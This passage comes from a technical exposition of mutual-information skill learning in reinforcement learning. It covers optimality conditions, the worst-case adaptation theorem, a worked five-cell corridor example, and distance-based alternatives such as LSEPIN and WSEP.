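The same conditions are standard in the theory of communication channels. *On the Search Algorithm for the Output Distribution* (2016) recounts that they are necessary and sufficient for channels with finitely many inputs and outputs. For these channels, the best mean output is unique even when several priors achieve it. *An Improved Lower Bound on Support Size of Capacity-Achieving Inputs* (2026) uses the same conditions for a channel whose input can be any number from 0 to 1. Because the conditions are sufficient, anyone can verify that a proposed skill set is optimal by computing divergences, without searching through the alternatives.

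*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves that the vertex and equal-distance results also hold for continuous states, as long as the maximum is finite and some skill set attains it.

### How many skills there are, and how many are missing

The equal-distance condition limits how many different skills the optimum can use. The mean occupancy has |S| − 1 unknowns, because its entries must add up to one, and the common divergence adds one more, for |S| in total. Each skill in use adds one equation, which sets its divergence from the mean equal to the common value. More than |S| equations in |S| unknowns normally have no solution, so the optimum uses at most |S| distinct skills, and extra labels can only duplicate them. It may use fewer, as in a three-state environment from Eysenbach and colleagues where only two skills receive any probability.

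The word "normally" refers to a regularity condition. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the vertices are not concyclic, meaning that no more than |S| of them lie at the same KL divergence from a common centre. Symmetric environments can violate this assumption. Suppose an agent chooses one of six doors, lands in one of three rooms, and stays there for good. The doors' landing probabilities are the six possible orderings of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If we count only time in the rooms, all six doors are vertices and are equally far from the uniform distribution. Choosing among all six with equal probability gives 2/3 of a bit of mutual information, although there are only three rooms. Using only two doors, with probabilities (2/3, 1/3, 0) and (0, 1/3, 2/3), half the time each gives the same amount.

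More than one skill set can therefore attain the exact optimum, even when the prior is free. *Task Adaptation from Skills* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a three-state case where two sets of three skills both maximize mutual information. One set is well spread out, while the other contains two skills with nearly the same occupancy.

There can be far more vertices than skills. A deterministic policy picks one of |A| actions in each state, so there are |A|^|S| such policies, and in some environments each one is a separate vertex. With 20 states and two actions, there could be about a million vertices, of which the optimum would use at most 20. Eysenbach and colleagues base their theorem on this gap, showing that, in general, no number of labels is enough to include every optimal policy. Yang and colleagues note that the skipped vertices are closer to the mean than the chosen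 skills are.

Letting the discriminator see actions as well as states doesn't solve the problem. It raises the limit to |S| × |A| skills, but the additional skills may differ only in their actions. In a worked example by Eysenbach and colleagues with three states and four actions, the optimum included 3 of the 6 state vertices, the same number as without actions. Yang and colleagues later gave a procedure that finds every vertex, but with a different objective. It places each new skill as far as possible, in Wasserstein distance, from every mixture of the earlier ones. It needs one round per vertex, so the 20-state case might need a million rounds.

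The theorem counts the missing policies but doesn't measure how much they matter. A missing vertex might be so close to a chosen one that an agent would lose almost no return by using the chosen skill instead, or it might be the only policy that crosses a bridge. We can only tell by examining a particular environment.

All these results also assume an idealized learner that knows every occupancy exactly and gives each skill its own parameters, so it can reach any point of the polytope. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that a single network holding all the skills may be unable to produce some occupancies. This would leave holes in the polytope or even split it into separate pieces, and nobody has worked out in general where the best skills would then lie. With continuous states, the maximum may also be infinite. Ji and colleagues construct an environment in which a continuum of skills has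 infinite mutual information.

### A corridor solved exactly

In a small corridor that satisfies the assumptions, the optimum still favors short trips. The corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 0 and makes four moves, each left, right or stay. Its occupancy is the average over the four steps after the start. Skill d walks to cell d and stops there. The episode has a fixed length, whereas Eysenbach and colleagues use discounting, but the geometry is the same. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) describes the fixed-length version, in which the vertices again correspond to deterministic policies.

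With a free prior, the exact optimum uses all five skills:

| Skill | Probability | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 0 | 0.370 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to 1 | 0.284 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to 2 | 0.177 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to 3 | 0.101 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Walk to 4 | 0.067 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Mean occupancy | | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.175 | 0.067 | 0.017 |

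The equal-distance condition is enough to derive these numbers by hand. The skill that stays at 0 has a divergence of −log₂ of cell 0's mean occupancy, which must equal I*, so that occupancy is 2^(−I*). The condition for the skill that walks to cell 1 gives cell 1 the same mean occupancy. The condition for the next skill fixes cell 2 at 0.472 times that value, and the next two skills give factors of 0.182 for cell 3 and 0.045 for cell 4. The five occupancies must add up to one, so 2^(I*) = 1 + 1 + 0.472 + 0.182 + 0.045, or about 2.70, and I* is 1.433 bits.

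The skills' probabilities can be computed one at a time, starting from the far end. Only one skill visits cell 4, and it spends a quarter of its time there, so its probability is four times the mean occupancy of cell 4, or 0.067. Subtracting its contribution from the mean occupancy of cell 3 leaves the contribution of the skill that stops at cell 3, which gives that skill's probability in the same way. Repeating this for each earlier cell gives the rest.

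To verify the result, we can break each skill's divergence down by cell. A cell contributes ρ(s|z) log₂(ρ(s|z) ÷ ρ(s)), in bits:

| Skill | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 0 | 1.433 | | | | | 1.433 |
| Walk to 1 | | 1.433 | | | | 1.433 |
| Walk to 2 | | −0.142 | 1.575 | | | 1.433 |
| Walk to 3 | | −0.142 | 0.129 | 1.446 | | 1.433 |
| Walk to 4 | | −0.142 | 0.129 | 0.473 | 0.973 | 1.433 |

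The totals agree, and no other behaviour is farther from the mean. There are 35 possible four-move paths in this corridor. Apart from the five skills, the two paths with the highest divergence go through cells 1, 2, 3 and back to 2, and through cells 1, 2, 2 and 3. Both score 1.09 bits. A randomized policy is a mixture of paths, and by convexity it can't be farther from the mean than the farthest path in the mixture. So 1.433 bits is the maximum over all policies.

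### Why short trips win

At this optimum, the agent stays at the start in 37% of episodes, goes no farther than the next cell in 65%, and walks to the end in fewer than 7%. Distant skills are rarer because they share a route, not because mutual information takes any account of distance. An agent that walks to cell 4 spends three of its four counted steps in cells where other skills also spend time, so an observer who sees it there can't be sure which skill is running, whereas an agent that stays at 0 is never confused with any other.

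The contrast is clearer when the five skills, one for each cell, are equally probable. The mutual information is then 1.259 bits, and the skills' divergences, from nearest to farthest, are 2.32, 1.51, 1.07, 0.75 and 0.64 bits. Staying at 0 contributes more than three times as much as walking to the end. When the prior is free, the program shifts probability from the far skills to the near ones until the divergences are equal. The far skills keep some probability because, as they become rarer, their end cells also become rarer in the mean occupancy, and a visit to a rare cell is more informative. The skill that stops in cell 4 spends only one step there, but that cell supplies 0.973 of the skill's 1.433 bits.

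If the shared route causes the effect, longer episodes should weaken it, because the walk then takes up a smaller part of the episode. The effect does weaken with forty moves instead of four. The same calculation then gives the five skills nearly uniform probabilities of 0.229, 0.215, 0.199, 0.185 and 0.172, and a maximum of 2.126 bits. The preference for staying near the start remains, but its strength depends on how much of the episode is spent travelling. It would be strong for a slow robot in short episodes, and weak for one that can reach its destination early and stay there.

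Scored by final cell, as in VIC, the five skills would not overlap at all.

### What a fixed prior changes

DIAYN's uniform prior rules out the optimum above, but the corridor agent can partly get around this by assigning two of its five equally likely labels to staying at 0 and dropping the walk to cell 4. Staying at 0 then has a total probability of 0.4, close to the ideal 0.370, and the mutual information rises from 1.259 to 1.384 bits, the maximum for five equally likely labels. A designer who expected five different behaviours would get four.

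But keeping the walk to cell 4 and dropping the one to cell 3 also gives exactly 1.384 bits. Both walks spend half their time beyond cell 2, where no other skill in the set goes. Spreading that half over two cells makes the skill no easier or harder to recognize.

With three equally likely skills, the objective again penalizes sharing cells but does not depend on how far a skill goes once it is on its own. Skills that stop at cells 0, 1 and 2 score 1.284 bits, and so do skills that stop at 0, 1 and 3 or at 0, 1 and 4. In each of these sets, only cell 1 is ambiguous. The third skill passes through it once, so an observer who sees the agent there will be 80% sure that it is following the skill that stops there. Skills that stop at 0, 2 and 4 score only 1.148 bits because two of them share both cell 1 and cell 2. This ambiguity lowers the score by 0.44 bits from the maximum of 1.585, compared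 with 0.30 for the other three sets.

Ji and colleagues give a simpler case where equally likely labels lose information. One skill always ends in the same state, and the other ends there only half the time. The best prior draws the unreliable skill with probability 2/5 and yields 0.322 bits, while a fixed prior of one half yields 0.311. They also prove that a continuous label removes the restriction to equal probabilities. If the label is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the corridor agent can stay in cell 0 when the number is below 0.370, walk to cell 1 for the next 0.284, and so on. Any continuous distribution works equally well, including the normal distribution that Park and colleagues used for their posing Ants. The exact optimum for agents with continuous labels is therefore, in principle, the free-prior one, while a DIAYN agent with fifty equally likely labels has a different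 optimum with its own ties.

### Is this optimum misspecified?

The policies at the exact optimum depend on the goal and the prior. The table lists scores for the best skill sets in the four-move corridor. The average return is calculated as in the maze, with each of the five cells equally likely to be the goal, except that travel time now counts.

| | Free prior | Five equal labels | Three equal labels |
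|---|---|---|---|
| Where the best skills stop | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 1, 2 and either 3 or 4 | 0, 1 and any of 2, 3 or 4 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 1.433 | 1.384 | 1.284 |
| Cells covered | 5 | 4 or 5 | 3, 4 or 5 |
| Vertices included | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Average return | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Best average return with that many skills | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

In every finite environment, the skills at the free-prior optimum together visit every state the agent can reach, so the optimum is not misspecified for state coverage. If the skills never visited some reachable state, its mean occupancy would be zero, and a policy that did visit it would be infinitely far from the mean. That would violate the optimality condition, which requires that no policy be farther from the mean than I*. If we divided Ant's states into finitely many cells by the robot's position on the floor, a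 set of skills that never left one square could not be the exact optimum, at least for a learner with a free prior and enough labels.

The visits may be very rare, though. In the corridor, there is about an even chance that none of ten skills drawn from the optimal prior reaches cell 4. The optimum therefore does less well if coverage is measured by how evenly the agent spreads its time than if it is measured by the number of cells visited. With a fixed prior, even the number of cells is no longer guaranteed. For three equally probable labels, several policies tie for the optimum, and they cover anywhere from 3 to 5 cells.

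If the goal is an optimal skill for every reward, the counting argument shows that the optimum is misspecified in general. The corridor is an exception when the prior is free. Every path through it has an occupancy that is a mixture of the five skills' occupancies, so its polytope has only five vertices, and the free-prior optimum includes them all. With five equal labels, the optimum is misspecified even in the corridor, because it gives two labels to the same skill when one label per cell would have covered every vertex. With three labels, no skill set could cover all five vertices, so the failure is due to the number of labels and not to mutual information.

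Average return is less affected. The free-prior and three-label optima do as well as any skill sets of their size, while the five-label optima score 0.05 lower than a set with one skill per cell. These results depend on the tasks. If a task rewarded only reaching the far end, sets that include the walk to cell 4 would do better, but the mutual information is the same for sets with and without it.

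The free-prior optimum minimizes worst-case regret after adaptation, so it is not misspecified if that is the goal. An optimum under a fixed prior does not necessarily minimize this regret. One of the two tied five-label optima never visits cell 4, so its penalty for adapting to a reward there is infinite, while the other's is finite.

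## The exact optimum as preparation for an unknown reward

Of the goals compared above, worst-case regret after adaptation best suits the free-prior optimum. Eysenbach and colleagues' main theorem concerns this goal, and to their knowledge it was the first proof that mutual-information skill learning is optimal in any sense. The theorem is also the closest thing to a theoretical argument against static skills, because it implies that the best preparation for an unknown task visits every state the agent can reach. Whether this argument applies to a robot that holds poses depends on what the theorem assumes about adaptation.

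### The adaptation game

The theorem describes a game with three moves. The designer chooses a starting occupancy ρ. An adversary who knows ρ chooses a reward r, which can be any real number in each state. The agent then learns r and changes its occupancy from ρ to ρ\*. If C is the polytope of reachable occupancies, the agent's cost is

$$V(\rho,r)=\min_{\rho^*\in C}\Big[\max_{\rho^+\in C}\sum_s\rho^+(s)r(s)-\sum_s\rho^*(s)r(s)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho)\Big].$$

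The first two terms are the regret, and the last is the penalty for adapting. The theorem says that

$$\min_{\rho\in C}\,\max_{r}\,V(\rho,r)=\max_{p(z)} I(S;Z),$$

and that the best starting point is the mean occupancy of the skills at the free-prior optimum. An agent can start there by drawing a skill from the optimal prior and running it. With logarithms to base 2, one unit of reward offsets one bit of divergence.

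### The proof

For a given reward, define a tilted version of the starting occupancy, which shifts weight towards rewarding states:

$$\rho_r(s)=\frac{\rho(s)\,2^{r(s)}}{Z_r},\qquad Z_r=\sum_s\rho(s)\,2^{r(s)}.$$

Writing out the logarithms gives an identity that holds for every distribution μ:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\rho)-\sum_s\mu(s)r(s)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\rho_r)-\log_2 Z_r.$$

The left side is the part of the cost that the agent controls. The right side is smallest when μ = ρ_r. An agent that could adopt any distribution would therefore move to the tilted distribution ρ_r, and its cost would be the best policy's return minus log₂ Z_r.

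Now take the adversary's side. Applying the identity to the best policy's occupancy ρ⁺ turns that cost into

$$\sum_s\rho^+(s)r(s)-\log_2 Z_r=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^+\,\|\,\rho)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^+\,\|\,\rho_r).$$

The last term can only reduce the cost, so the adversary wants it to be zero. It is zero when the tilted distribution equals ρ⁺, which happens for the reward

$$r(s)=\log_2\frac{\rho^+(s)}{\rho(s)}.$$

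This reward is positive where ρ⁺ spends more time than the starting occupancy and negative where it spends less. If ρ⁺ avoids a state altogether, the formula asks for an infinite penalty there, and a large finite penalty comes as close as the adversary likes. The adversary can aim at any reachable occupancy, so it picks the one farthest from ρ. That leaves the designer with the problem

$$\min_{\rho\in C}\,\max_{\rho^+\in C}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^+\,\|\,\rho),$$

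which amounts to finding the point whose farthest reachable policy is as near as possible.

The information theorists Robert Gallager and Boris Ryabko showed in 1979 that the solution to this kind of problem equals the maximum mutual information. Ji and colleagues use a formula that makes the reason clear. For any skill set with mean occupancy ρ̄, and any distribution q,

$$\sum_z p(z)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,q)=I(S;Z)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\rho\,\|\,q).$$

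The left side is an average, so at least one skill must be at least that far from q. For the optimal skills, this average is at least I\*, so every starting point is at least I\* from some policy. By the equal-distance condition, the mean of the optimal skills has a worst-case distance of exactly I\*. Any other q has a larger worst-case distance, by at least its divergence from that mean, so the best starting point is unique even when several skill sets reach the optimum.

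### Repairing one step

The published proof implicitly assumes that the agent can move to the tilted distribution, but often no policy can produce it. In the four-move corridor, suppose the agent starts from the optimal mean occupancy and the reward is 10 in cell 4 and zero elsewhere. The tilted distribution puts 95% of its probability on cell 4, but no policy can keep the agent there more than a quarter of the time. The formula then gives −1.7 for the sum of regret and divergence, which can never be negative.

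The theorem still holds because the formula is wrong only for rewards that the adversary has no reason to choose. For an upper bound, consider an agent that always moves all the way to the best policy ρ⁺, which is reachable by definition. It has no regret, so its regret plus divergence is D(ρ⁺‖ρ), which is at most the divergence of the farthest reachable policy. For a lower bound, let the agent use unreachable distributions too. The extra options can only lower the sum, but the adversary can still force it up to the divergence of the farthest reachable policy by choosing the reward above. The two bounds coincide, so for every starting point the worst-case sum is exactly that divergence.

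### The game in the corridor

Suppose the adversary chooses a reward to make the agent walk to cell 4. If the agent starts from the free-prior optimum, that reward is about −0.57, 0.51, 1.89 and 3.89 in cells 1 to 4, with a very large penalty in cell 0. The agent's best reply is to walk to cell 4, with no regret and a divergence of 1.433 bits. The adversary would do equally well targeting any of the other four skills, since all five are equally far from the mean.

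Because the corridor's polytope has only five vertices, the worst-case cost of other starting points is easy to compute:

| Skills that supply the starting point | Mutual information (bits) | Worst-case cost (bits) | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-prior optimum | 1.433 | 1.433 | All five tie |
| The same five skills, equally likely | 1.259 | 2.32 | Stay at 0 |
| Five equal labels, stopping at 0, 0, 1, 2, 4 | 1.384 | 1.74 | Walk to 1 |
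| Five equal labels, stopping at 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.384 | Unbounded | Walk to 4 |
| Two equal labels, stopping at 0 and 4 | 1 | 3 | Walk to 1 |
| Two equal labels, stopping at 0 and 1 | 1 | Unbounded | Anything past cell 1 |

The first two rows have the same skills and differ only in their probabilities, which changes the worst case by almost one bit. The two skill sets in the last two rows have the same mutual information, the maximum for two labels, even though one prepares the agent for every task in the corridor and the other allows an unlimited loss.

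### What follows for static skills

The skills at the free-prior optimum together visit every reachable state, and missing one increases the agent's worst-case loss in the game. Suppose that all of an agent's skills stay in the first room of a building. The adversary places a reward R on one state beyond the door, where the best policy could spend a share m of its time. Any occupancy that includes that state is infinitely far from the starting point, so the agent does best to stay in the room and lose mR. Since R has no limit, neither does the worst-case loss, whereas the loss at the free-prior optimum never exceeds log₂|S|.

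The same reasoning gives a minimum for how much time the skills must spend in each state. If some policy can spend a share m of its time in state s, and h(m) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability m, then the optimal mean occupancy satisfies

$$\bar\rho(s)\ \ge\ 2^{-(I^*+h(m))/m}.$$

If the agent can spend the whole episode in s, the guaranteed share for s is 1/|S|, the share it would have if the agent divided its time evenly among all states. If the agent can spend only half the episode there, the guarantee drops to 1/(4|S|²). With a hundred states, that is one part in 40,000, and at a tenth of the episode the guarantee is about 2⁻⁷¹, too small to distinguish from zero in an experiment. The actual share can be much higher than these lower limits. For cell 4 of the corridor, the limit is 0.002 and the actual share is 0.017. Still, full coverage guarantees little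 for states that take most of an episode to reach, which are the states that static skills miss.

The result also depends on the free prior and on having enough labels, as the last rows of the table show. So a DIAYN agent can reach its own optimum with fifty poses on one square of floor without contradicting the theorem.

Another condition is that the adversary can choose rewards of any size. If rewards had to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that did not adapt would lose at most 1, whatever states its skills had missed. With these bounds, and in the extreme case where the agent cannot adapt at all, the starting occupancy with the lowest worst-case regret in the corridor is 5/12 in cell 0, 5/12 in cell 1 and 1/6 in cell 2. That regret is 7/12, and the agent never visits cells 3 or 4. The tasks of staying in cell 0, stopping in cell 1 and stopping in cell 2 already make a regret of 7/12 unavoidable,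 and spending less time in those cells to visit the far end would increase it. Full coverage therefore follows from mutual information and unlimited rewards together, and most benchmark tasks have limited rewards.

Finally, the argument holds only if mutual information has a finite maximum. Ji and colleagues show that the maximum can be infinite when states are continuous. In their environment, each of K skills jumps straight to its own target state and stays there, and all the targets can lie inside a ball of radius ε. Under discounting, the mutual information is γ log K, which grows without limit as K increases. But if the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the returns of any two skills differ by at most 2γε. With γ = 0.99, 1,024 skills and a ball one millimetre in radius, the mutual information is 9.9 bits, but choosing the best skill instead of the worst adds less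 than 0.002 to the return when distance is in metres.

### How realistic the adaptation is

The guarantee covers the average of the skills as a starting point, not any single skill, although users of these methods normally start from a single skill. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* describes the usual procedure, in which the user picks a skill and trains it further on the task's reward. By the theorem's own measure, a single skill is usually a terrible starting point. An agent that stays in cell 0 is infinitely far from one that walks to cell 1, because it never visits that cell. On the other hand, an agent with all five corridor skills could pick the right one and have no regret and no need to adapt, yet the theorem assigns it a penalty of 1.433 bits.

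The average also doesn't require separate skills, because the reachable occupancies form a convex set and a single randomized policy can therefore match it. That policy would be an equally good starting point. The theorem therefore supports maximizing mutual information to find a good starting distribution, but it isn't a reason to keep the skills afterward.

In the theorem, the agent adapts by changing its occupancy directly. Eysenbach and colleagues show that this is equivalent to one step of natural gradient descent, which measures step size by how much a distribution changes, here the distribution over states. They call this a very strong hypothetical algorithm. A real agent changes the weights of a network and learns from experience how this affects which states it visits. It also has to discover the reward, while the agent in the theorem knows it in every state. If a safe opens only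 after twenty correct moves, the theorem's penalty for reaching the open safe depends only on how often the starting policy already opens it, not on how many failed attempts a real agent would need to learn the combination.

The relative weight on adaptation, at least, does not affect the best starting point. If the divergence counted ten times as much, the adversary would multiply its rewards by ten, and the value of the game would rise tenfold. This again assumes that the adversary can choose rewards of any size.

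### Average tasks instead of the worst one

Ji and colleagues prove a result for random tasks, since real tasks are not chosen by an adversary. They draw an independent normally distributed reward for each state, with mean zero and variance |S|, and let the agent pick its best trained skill without adapting further. This setting is much closer to ordinary practice than the adaptation game. The expected return of the chosen skill is at least about 0.34 per bit of mutual information.

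The bound still allows skills with less mutual information to earn higher returns. Ji and colleagues compare two environments. In the first, two skills each reach their own target with certainty. In the second, three skills each reach their own target with probability 23/30 and each of the other two with probability 7/60. Counting only time at the targets, the mutual information is 1 bit in the first environment and 0.57 in the second. But the best skill's expected return is about 0.80 in the first and 0.95 in the second, where the agent can choose among three skills. The bound also requires rewards that vary equally in every state. Ji and colleagues show that, with a different distribution of rewards, skills can have any amount of mutual information and still bring no benefit, because every task gives all of them the same return.

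In *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) instead make each task a single goal state, drawn uniformly from all states. They consider three ways to score success: the discounted share of time spent at the goal, being there at one exact step, or getting there before a deadline. The best behaviour can depend on the score. An agent that has to cross a river might do best under one score by jumping, which is fast but usually fails, and under another by walking round to a bridge. For each score, they identify a matching version of the mutual-information objective, for which more distinguishable skills allow the agent's behaviour to depend more strongly on the goal. They consider the worst-case regret theorem only a partial explanation of why skill learning helps with later tasks.

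Drawing goals uniformly from the states can favor skills that pose over skills that travel. If a robot's state space contains many postures for each position on the floor, many of the goals will differ only in posture, and skills that pose will be rated higher than a designer who cares about position would rate them.

### Starting from the nearest skill

Yang and colleagues object that a theorem about the average skill offers little insight into methods that start from one skill. They measure the worst-case adaptation cost from the nearest skill instead:

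$$\mathrm{WAC}=\max_r\,\min_z D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,\rho^r\big),$$

where ρ^r is the occupancy of the best policy for reward r. For this cost to be low, every possible target must have a skill nearby. Yang and colleagues therefore want skills to be separable, meaning that an observer can tell from a state which skill produced it, and diverse, meaning that they spread over many potentially useful behaviours. Skills that are not separable cannot be diverse, however many there are.

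Maximizing mutual information guarantees neither property. Besides the ties between well-spread and bunched skill sets, Yang and colleagues give a three-state example with four equally likely labels. Several vertices are equally far from the optimal mean occupancy of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). Four equally likely skills can have this mean only if two labels are on (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and the other two are on (0.2, 0.1, 0.7). These skills reach the maximum of 0.365 bits, but they are two pairs of identical skills.

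To detect such failures, they propose a measure called LSEPIN, for "least separability and informativeness". For each skill z, let 1_z be the answer to the yes-or-no question of whether z is running. LSEPIN is the information that a state gives about this question, for the skill where it gives the least:

$$\mathrm{LSEPIN}=\min_z I(S;1_z).$$

With four equally likely skills that never share a state, the mutual information between the state and whether a particular skill is active is 0.81 bits. If each skill is instead identical to one other and shares no states with the remaining two, it falls to 0.31 bits.

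The argument that connects this measure to adaptation uses the same formula as the capacity proof, with the target ρ^r in place of q. The average divergence of the skills from the target is

$$C=I(S;Z)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\rho\,\|\,\rho^r),$$

which is the same for every skill set that maximizes mutual information, because they all have the same mean occupancy. Let z be the skill farthest from the target, at a divergence of D_z. Removing its contribution from the average leaves a bound on the nearest skill:

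$$\min_{z'}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho(\cdot\mid z')\,\|\,\rho^r)\le\frac{C-p(z)D_z}{1-p(z)}.$$

Suppose C is 2 bits and D_z is 4 bits. If z has a probability of 0.1, the nearest skill is at most 1.78 bits from the target. If z has a probability of 0.3, the limit drops to 1.14 bits, because the distant skill accounts for more of a fixed average, so the others must be closer. Yang and colleagues prove that, among optimal skill sets that share z, a higher I(S;1_z) goes with a higher p(z), and so with a lower limit. They state in their theorem that the distance itself is lower, but their proof shows only that the limit is lower. To get from single skills to LSEPIN, they also assume that the targets are all equally far from the mean and that each skill's bound matters equally, which they argue is reasonable when the state space is large.

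In many environments, the bound is infinite. The optimal mean occupancy includes every reachable state, so its divergence from the target is finite only if the target policy also visits every reachable state. None of the five skills in the four-move corridor visits them all. The bound is informative mainly in environments random enough that every policy visits every reachable state, such as the three-state examples that Yang and colleagues use.

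Yang and colleagues also reverse the direction of the KL divergence, which weakens the case against static skills. Suppose a robot's skill is to stand at the start for the whole episode, and the target policy spends a tenth of its time there before crossing the building. Under the reversed direction, the static skill's divergence from this target is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, however large the building is. If the agent has instead learned to cross the building and the task is to stand still, the divergence is infinite. In the original adaptation game, the divergence is infinite for the agent that has only learned to stand still.

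A designer can use LSEPIN to find duplicate skills, but not to make a robot travel, because it is no better than mutual information at detecting a lack of movement. For N equally likely skills, LSEPIN is highest when no two of them share a state. With fifty skills the maximum is 0.14 bits, and a robot can reach it with fifty different poses on one square of floor or with fifty journeys that share no states. LSEPIN also doesn't break the tie between the two optimal sets of five labels in the corridor, because it is 0.32 bits whether the longest walk ends at cell 3 or cell 4.

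### Replacing KL divergence with distance

Yang and colleagues' other proposals do take distance into account. The Wasserstein distance between two occupancies is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn the first into the second. In the corridor, the distance from staying at 0 to walking to cell 1 is 1, and the distance to walking to cell 4 is 2.5. Both pairs have infinite KL divergence. The first new objective, WSEP, adds up the Wasserstein distances between all pairs of skills:

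$$\mathrm{WSEP}=\sum_{z}\sum_{z'\ne z}W\big(\rho(\cdot\mid z),\rho(\cdot\mid z')\big).$$

Yang and colleagues prove that the skills that maximize WSEP are vertices, assuming that the distance is strictly convex. Unlike with mutual information, these vertices need not be equally far from the mean. In one example, three actions lead to three states with probabilities (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), whatever the current state. Maximizing mutual information uses only the first two, because the third is too close to their average. If all states are one unit apart, WSEP for three skills is highest when they use all three vertices, at 2.8, compared with at most 2.4 when two of the skills are the same.

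WSEP works less well in the corridor. With two skills, it selects staying at 0 and walking to cell 4, which breaks the tie in favour of travel. With five skills, one for each cell, its objective is 25. Putting two skills at each extreme raises the objective to 30, and the fifth can then be any policy, because whatever distance it gains from one extreme it loses from the other. The fifth skill need not even be a vertex, because the ordinary Wasserstein distance on a line is not strictly convex. So WSEP still makes the agent move, but most of its labels are wasted. Yang and colleagues describe a different case where WSEP misses a vertex, and another where skills that are farther apart are also farther from the remaining vertices.

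They also relate WSEP to the mean adaptation cost, or MAC, which is the average distance from each missing vertex to its nearest skill. Let V be the set of vertices, Z the learned skills and L_z the total distance from skill z to all the vertices. Their proof gives

$$\mathrm{MAC}\le\frac{\sum_{z\in Z}L_z-\mathrm{WSEP}}{|V\setminus Z|\,|Z|}.$$

The printed theorem multiplies WSEP by |Z| − 1, but this factor does not appear in the proof, and the corridor shows that it is a mistake. One set of three skills that maximizes WSEP there is staying at 0, walking to 1 and walking to 4. Its true MAC is 0.5. The bound above gives 1.17, while the printed version gives −0.5, which is impossible for a distance. Even the corrected bound does not guarantee that a higher WSEP helps, because the distances L_z also change when the skills change.

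The second proposal, PWSEP, is the procedure mentioned earlier that finds every vertex by placing each new skill far from all mixtures of the previous ones. In the corridor, suppose the first round finds the walk to cell 4. The second then finds staying at 0, at a distance of 2.5. The next three rounds add the walks to cells 1, 2 and 3, at distances of 1, 0.75 and 0.25, after which no policy lies outside the mixtures. Five rounds therefore recover all five vertices without duplicates. The general proof relies on the same geometry. A vertex not yet found cannot be a mixture of other policies, so its distance from the mixtures is positive, and the farthest policy can always be a vertex. If several vertices tie, the points between them may tie too, so Yang and colleagues add a step to move the skill to a vertex.

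Both objectives require a way to measure distance between states. Yang and colleagues suggest physical distance for robots, but acknowledge that choosing a suitable measure requires prior knowledge of the environment. If the measure gave joint angles as much weight as position, a robot could still raise either score by taking different poses.

### Testing the new objectives

Yang and colleagues trained agents in a continuous maze and plotted their paths. The skills of agents that also optimized LSEPIN overlapped less than those of an agent trained on mutual information with an exploration bonus. Skills trained with WSEP or PWSEP ended up farther apart, with WSEP scores of about 31, compared with 15 for the mutual-information agent. The PWSEP agent did not find everything it should in theory. Its last skill moved away from the others instead of entering an unexplored branch of the maze, which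 Yang and colleagues attribute to a local optimum.

The agent trained to maximize mutual information had the lowest estimated mutual information of the five, 788 against 942 to 1,090 for the others. This looks like a training shortfall, but the estimator makes it hard to be sure. It uses distances between sampled states, so its results are not in bits and rise when skills move apart, even if the skills were already perfectly distinguishable.

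Yang and colleagues compared three agents in the Ant environment on tasks that required reaching set positions: one untrained, one trained on mutual information with LSEPIN, and one trained with a specially tuned version of DADS. Their average returns were −0.95, −0.46 and −0.37. Across the three agents, the correlation with return was 0.95 for LSEPIN, 0.93 for WSEP and 0.92 for mutual information itself. Yang and colleagues take the results as support for their theory, but with only three agents, even unrelated quantities would show a correlation of 0.95 or stronger, in either direction, about a fifth of the time. Almost any measure of skill quality would also have ranked the untrained agent last.

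## When small differences already reach the maximum

With three equally likely labels, the corridor agent could reach the maximum by stopping in nearby cells or by walking to the far end. Park and colleagues believe that Ant has the same kind of tie, but among infinitely many maxima, and that training settles on the easiest one. The claim about maxima is mathematical and holds with some qualifications, but the claim about training has to be tested with experiments.

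### Renaming the states

Let f be a function that gives every state a new name, with no two states sharing one. Then

$$I(f(S);Z)=I(S;Z).$$

With finitely many states, f(S) equals f(s) exactly when S equals s, so the probabilities in the formula, and therefore their sum, don't change. With continuous states, a smooth f stretches some regions and squeezes others, which divides the probability density at each point by a local stretching factor. This factor is the same for one skill's density and for the mean density over all skills, so it cancels in their ratio.

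Mutual information between skills and states does not change when the states are relabeled one-to-one, so multiplying every distance by a thousand leaves it unchanged. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* cites this invariance as the reason maximizing mutual information need not lead an agent to cover more ground.

Two skill sets can tie, however, only if the agent can carry out both. Swapping the names of cells 0 and 4 in the four-move corridor turns the skill of staying at 0 into the skill of spending the whole episode in cell 4, which no policy can do. DIAYN's optimum could therefore favor short trips in the corridor even though distance doesn't directly affect the score.

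### Once skills stop overlapping

The KL form of mutual information shows where the reward for separating skills runs out. With N equally likely skills, the mean occupancy of a state is at least 1/N of any single skill's occupancy of it. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore never more than N:

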